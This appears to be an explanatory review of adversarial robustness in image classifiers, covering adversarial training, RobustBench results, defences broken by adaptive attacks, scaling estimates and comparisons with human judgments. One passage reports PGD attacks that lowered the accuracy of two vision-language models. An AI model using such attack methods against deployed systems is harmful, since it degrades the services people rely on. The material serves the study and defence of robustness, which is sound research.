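In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues showed that learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an accurate one. They used two classes with the same amount of Gaussian noise. A small calculation with a similar setup illustrates the effect.

Suppose each of 3,072 coordinates averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 4. A linear classifier uses the average of its training examples as its weights, after reversing the signs of those from the negative class. With one training example, each weight is 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 4. The classifier is still more than 99.9% accurate, because the noise in its weights mostly cancels out on new examples. But an attacker can exploit every weight, including the noisy ones. If the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.5, accuracy drops to about 2%. With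 16 training examples, the standard deviation of the noise falls to 1, and accuracy under the same attack is above 99.9%.

This works because averaging removes the noise from the weights. Ordinary network training seems to gain much less from extra data. Richardson and Weiss saw no significant improvement with up to a million images, and Kindermans and Staats' curve classifier was still fragile after 66 million.

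Sun and colleagues found a different pattern when they trained ordinary networks on increasingly large subsets of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, then added images from a generator. As the data grew, the share of correctly classified images that the networks still classified correctly after an attack first fell and then rose, eventually approaching 100%.

The rise in measured robustness may be misleading, because the loss gradients shrank towards 0 as the networks became more confident. Scaling up all the logits also shrinks the gradients without moving the boundary, and an attack that follows the loss gradient may then fail because it has no usable direction. Sun and colleagues argue that the robustness is real because they added no mechanism to hide the gradients, but training can make gradients vanish without one. Measuring the distance to the boundary would be a better test.

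### Would more parameters help?

A network may also be too small to fit its data smoothly. The Lipschitz constant L of a score is the fastest rate at which the score can change as the image changes. If the score at an image is at least 1 on the correct side, the boundary must be at least 1/L away. According to Frei and colleagues, a 2021 theorem by Bubeck and Sellke shows that, under certain assumptions, a network with too few parameters cannot fit its training data with a small L.

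Extra parameters may therefore be necessary for robustness, but they don't guarantee it. In the clustered data that Frei and colleagues studied, gradient flow finds a fragile solution at any width, even at widths where a robust solution exists.

### Architecture, training rule or data?

Richardson and Weiss blame the learning method, because the best classifier for their images was robust and changing the network's size did not help. But they compared a convolutional network with an SVM, which differs in both architecture and training, so their comparison cannot separate the two effects. Min and Vidal kept gradient-based training and changed only the activation function, and this produced a different boundary on clustered data. The bias toward a fragile boundary therefore comes from the architecture and the training rule together.

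Adversarial training moved the decision boundary of Paiton and colleagues' ResNet-50 away from the images, so the architecture alone does not rule out a more robust boundary. The kind of training data seems to matter more than the amount. Kindermans and Staats made their classifier far more robust just by adding noise to its training images.

Robustness may reduce accuracy more on real photographs than on Richardson and Weiss's symmetric images. The relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues found fragile patterns that help predict the class, so a robust classifier may lose some accuracy by ignoring them. On five tasks with real face photographs, Richardson and Weiss's radial SVM was again more robust than the network, but its accuracy was 0.3 to 5 percentage points lower. Richardson and Weiss did little tuning, so this gap does not show how much accuracy a robust classifier has to lose.

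## Can training put the boundary where people would put it?

Ordinary training lowers the loss on unaltered photographs, whereas adversarial training keeps each photograph's correct label but lowers the loss on the worst version an attack can find within the budget.

### Training on the worst case

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a problem with two parts:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

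Here θ is the list of weights, x a training image, y its label and L the loss. Each training step starts with the inner maximum, the attacker's problem, by using PGD to search for the change δ that raises the loss most at the current weights. Backpropagation then works on the outer minimum, the trainer's problem, by adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. A different change may raise the loss most after this adjustment, so the next pass has to attack the image again.

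If the highest loss that any permitted change to an image could cause were small enough, no permitted change could fool the network on that image. PGD may miss the worst change, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee this robustness. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would do little better than PGD. Their CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate under their strongest attack, and a later, tougher set of attacks lowered that only to 44.04%.

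Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because every attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues report that a training step takes nine times the usual compute when PGD takes ten steps. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network must be much larger to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images accurately, and inferred that a robust boundary can have a more complicated shape.

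### The best networks so far

The public leaderboard RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. If another attack reduces a network's accuracy further, RobustBench lists the lower figure. The table gives selected results for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Year | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | – | 94.78% | 0% |
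| WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarial training | 2024 | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The robust WideResNet-28-10 was built with adversarial training and 20 million synthetic images. It was 2.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary network of the same design.

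Robustness is much lower with 100 classes than with ten. The best CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench classifies 75.22% of unaltered images correctly and 42.66% under attack. On ImageNet, where the standard budget is 4/255, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the top entry's robust accuracy as 62.12%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% on ImageNet under ℓ∞ attacks, using a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. When Bunzel reviewed the leaderboard in July 2026, its newest networks were still from 2024.

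MeanSparse shows why the leaderboard needs its second figure. It adds an operation to a trained network that suppresses small variations in the features. Under AutoAttack, it raised the 73.71% network's accuracy to 75.28% and the 71.07% network's to 72.08%. Attacks adapted to the operation reduced these to 73.10% and 68.94%, below the networks' original scores. The apparent gain on CIFAR-100 disappeared in the same way. The operation had made it harder for a standard attack to find adversarial examples without making the networks more robust.

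### Noise and filters

A newer defence cleans the image before the network classifies it. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add random noise to every pixel and then apply a bilateral filter many times. This filter averages each pixel with neighbours of similar brightness, which smooths surfaces but keeps edges. They also train the network on images treated the same way.

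Whether filtering an altered image or adding noise to it helps should depend on the geometry of the decision boundary. A filter should move the image back towards realistic ones, which helps unless the boundary is very close to the original. Noise should move the image out of a region of wrong answers only if that region is thin.

They first tried this on a small CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training. Under an ℓ∞ attack of about 8/255, accuracy was 0.2% with no defence, 1.0% with the filter, 25.5% with noise and 36.5% with both. The filter alone barely helped, which counts against the idea that attacks work mainly by adding unrealistic fine detail, although a bilateral filter is only a rough way of making an image realistic.

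Noise also hinders the attacker, because the gradient changes with every random draw. An attacker who knows about the noise can average the gradient over many draws. When Stalder and colleagues did this, the small network's accuracy with both treatments fell from 36.5% to 18.9%, so about half of the apparent protection came from the noise disrupting the attack.

The next table shows what the treatment added to adversarial training.

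| Network | Untreated, AutoAttack | Treated, AutoAttack | Treated, noise-aware AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4 | 58.28% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 64.40% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WideResNet-82-12 | 71.41% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

The fairer figure for the largest network is 73.00%, just short of a record, though its other figure of 74.32% would be one. Training it took only about 35% of the computation used for the 73.71% network. The largest network's accuracy on unaltered images was 90.12%, compared with 93.04% for the untreated version, which had trained on three times as many synthetic images.

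Stalder and colleagues also wrote an attack specifically for their filter and ran it on the two smaller designs. The filter still helped, but its unusually large advantage at big budgets disappeared, and they attribute that part to obstructed gradients. Because the filter's designers ran this test themselves, what happened to MeanSparse is a reason to wait for other people's attacks before relying on the remaining gain.

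### What robustness costs in accuracy

Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. Where the accuracy of an ordinary network of identical design was known, the robust networks were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 (at 8/255), 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. These averages include many early networks, and they depend on which accuracy figure is used for the ordinary network. For example, Bunzel uses 96.0% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, while RobustBench measured 94.78% for its own. That 1.22-point difference is large compared with the accuracy lost by the best recent robust networks on CIFAR-10.

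*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) allows a cleaner comparison, because it trained each design at several budgets on ImageNet100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images. (The sizes of the budgets indicate that they are ℓ2 distances.)

| Training budget | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-50-2 | DenseNet-161 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
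| 0 (ordinary) | 79.00% | 80.50% | 83.30% | 82.52% |
| 0.25 | 79.28% | 80.22% | 83.24% | 80.02% |
| 0.5 | 77.16% | 79.92% | 82.16% | 78.62% |
| 1 | 74.30% | 75.64% | 81.20% | 73.86% |
| 3 | 69.88% | 69.22% | 76.26% | 66.46% |

Training at 0.25 barely reduced the accuracy of three of the four designs on unaltered images, and it raised their accuracy under attacks of that size by 21 to 28 points. ResNet-50, for example, rose from 45.92% to 73.60%. Ordinary training had therefore not produced the more robust boundary that these designs could reach with about the same accuracy, and much of their fragility to very small changes was not needed for accuracy.

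At a budget of 3, every design lost between 7 and 16 points of accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts this, since a larger budget lets the attacker reverse more of the patterns that help predict the class. But a network can also lose accuracy because the task has become too hard for its size or its training set. On CIFAR-10, the robust networks with the highest ordinary accuracy trained on millions of extra images, so at least part of the usual loss comes from a shortage of data.

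### How far more computing power would go

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness grows with scale. They adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted the loss on attacked test images with a formula:

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. A, B, α, β and E are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large both became, and it was lower when the synthetic images were more realistic.

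With good synthetic images, the best way to use extra computation is to enlarge the network and the training set at about the same rate. A hundred times the computation should go into a network about nine times as large and a training set about eleven times as large. Earlier record holders had used networks that were too big for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues used this formula to train a network less than a third the size of an earlier one with 267 million parameters. With the same amount of computation, the smaller network's robust accuracy was about one percentage point higher. Their largest run used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and produced the network with 73.71% robust accuracy.

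Even with unlimited, perfectly realistic synthetic images, the fitted curve levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance, also estimated at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors of the time. This is on the order of a billion times the computation used for the study's best network. An extrapolation this large could easily be wrong, and it covers only one family of networks and one training method. Still, it suggests that scaling up the present method will not solve the problem soon.

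Scale without adversarial training has not solved the problem either. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked two models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. Untargeted PGD made both less accurate. Llama 3.2 Vision started with lower accuracy but lost less of it, particularly under larger changes. The attacker did not have to get round a defence in either case, and one attack method is not enough to establish that Llama 3.2 Vision is more robust. Both models came out before 2025, so they represent an earlier generation.

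### Why 100% is the wrong target

The plateau near 90% may be partly due to the images rather than the networks. Under AutoAttack, Bartoldson and colleagues' best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including 632 that it got wrong even without the attack. Three members of the research team classified about 64% of the altered versions correctly. If people would also classify the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

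Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the missing 10% or so to attacks that produce images inconsistent with their labels, but their figures suggest that some CIFAR-10 photographs are also hard to recognise at 32 × 32 pixels even before any attack. The three people's accuracy was about 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals. They misread between 11% and 15% of the originals too, depending on whether that 25% means percentage points or a proportion. The attack therefore did not cause 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points of human error.

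GPT-4, a fourth judge, classified 44.12% of the altered images correctly. The attack had not targeted GPT-4, but without a score for the original images, we can't tell how much of its error the attack caused.

The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four judges named its class correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most of the judges made the same mistake as the network, so the attack had apparently produced a recognisable picture of the wrong class. The others showed nothing clear.

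To score 100%, a network would have to keep answering "horse" for a picture that people now see as something else. Adversarial training also pushes networks towards this, because it keeps the original label however the attack changes the picture. Bartoldson and colleagues found early signs that attacks used in training also produce invalid images. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, so most of its failures are still real errors. The estimate for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%.

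The human figure is not a fixed ceiling, though, because the attack searched for changes that would fool one particular network and affected people only incidentally. A search aimed at people might find misleading changes within the same size limit for many more photographs. The close match between the human estimate and the fitted plateau could also be a coincidence, since a different network would have given the judges different images.

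### Attacks that influence people

Attacks made for ordinary networks have some effect on people too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) gave computer models a first processing stage like that of human vision and selected adversarial examples that transferred strongly between them. These examples influenced people's classifications when viewing time was short. Bartoldson and colleagues note that such images fool people only when viewing time is limited. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) also reported that small perturbations made for networks bias people's choices above chance.

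A bias above chance can be very weak. Suppose people choose between two labels and pick the one the attacker wanted 53% of the time. This would happen if the perturbation decided only about 6 choices in every 100 and the other 94 split evenly. Perturbations of similar or smaller size fool an ordinary network on nearly every image.

An attacker can calculate a network's gradient but not a person's, so people have been tested only on attacks transferred from networks. The experiments show that people and networks share some sensitivity to these patterns, which fits the view that attacks often alter real, if faint, evidence about the class. They don't show how robust a person would be against an attack designed for that person. Each person's vision might have its own weaknesses that nobody knows how to find.

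Attacks on adversarially trained networks mislead people more easily than attacks on standard networks do, even when people have time to look. This suggests that adversarial training moves the boundary closer to where people would put it, at least in the directions these attacks take.

### Robust networks and people on the same pictures

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*) tested whether networks' boundaries match people's on images further from the training photographs. They used four ImageNet networks adversarially trained at 4/255, two convolutional networks and two transformers. They searched a generator's latent space for pictures on which two of the networks confidently disagreed. For example, the search might reward the first network's confidence in "lion" and the second's in "race car". The search used only the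 networks' outputs, so misleading gradients could not obstruct it.

The search covered every pair of networks and every pairing of eight classes, producing 1,008 pictures. Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. The majority vote of the other nine predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks that the search targeted agreed with people only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. They did no better on pictures that all ten people labelled the same way.

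These near-chance figures don't establish that the networks' boundaries are far from people's. The two targeted networks always gave opposite answers, so any label a person chose matched exactly one of them. The average over the four networks therefore had to be about 50%, even if their boundaries were nearly right and the search had found rare exceptions. The result does show that none of the four was much closer to people than the others. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's outputs, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

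A better comparison is with 17 other robust networks that were not used in the search. On average, they agreed with individual people on 67.3% of the pictures, and the best of them reached 73.2%, while people agreed with one another on 81.3%. This gap probably still exaggerates the difference between networks and people. The search selected pictures that robust networks classify differently, and similar networks will tend to disagree on those pictures too, but it did not select for disagreement among people.

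Among the 17 networks, the more robust ones did not agree with people significantly more often, though a sample this small could miss a modest relationship. Robustness may not help here because adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer constant only within a few brightness levels of each training image. The generated pictures lie well outside those small regions, where the method gives the network no direct information about where the boundary between classes should be.
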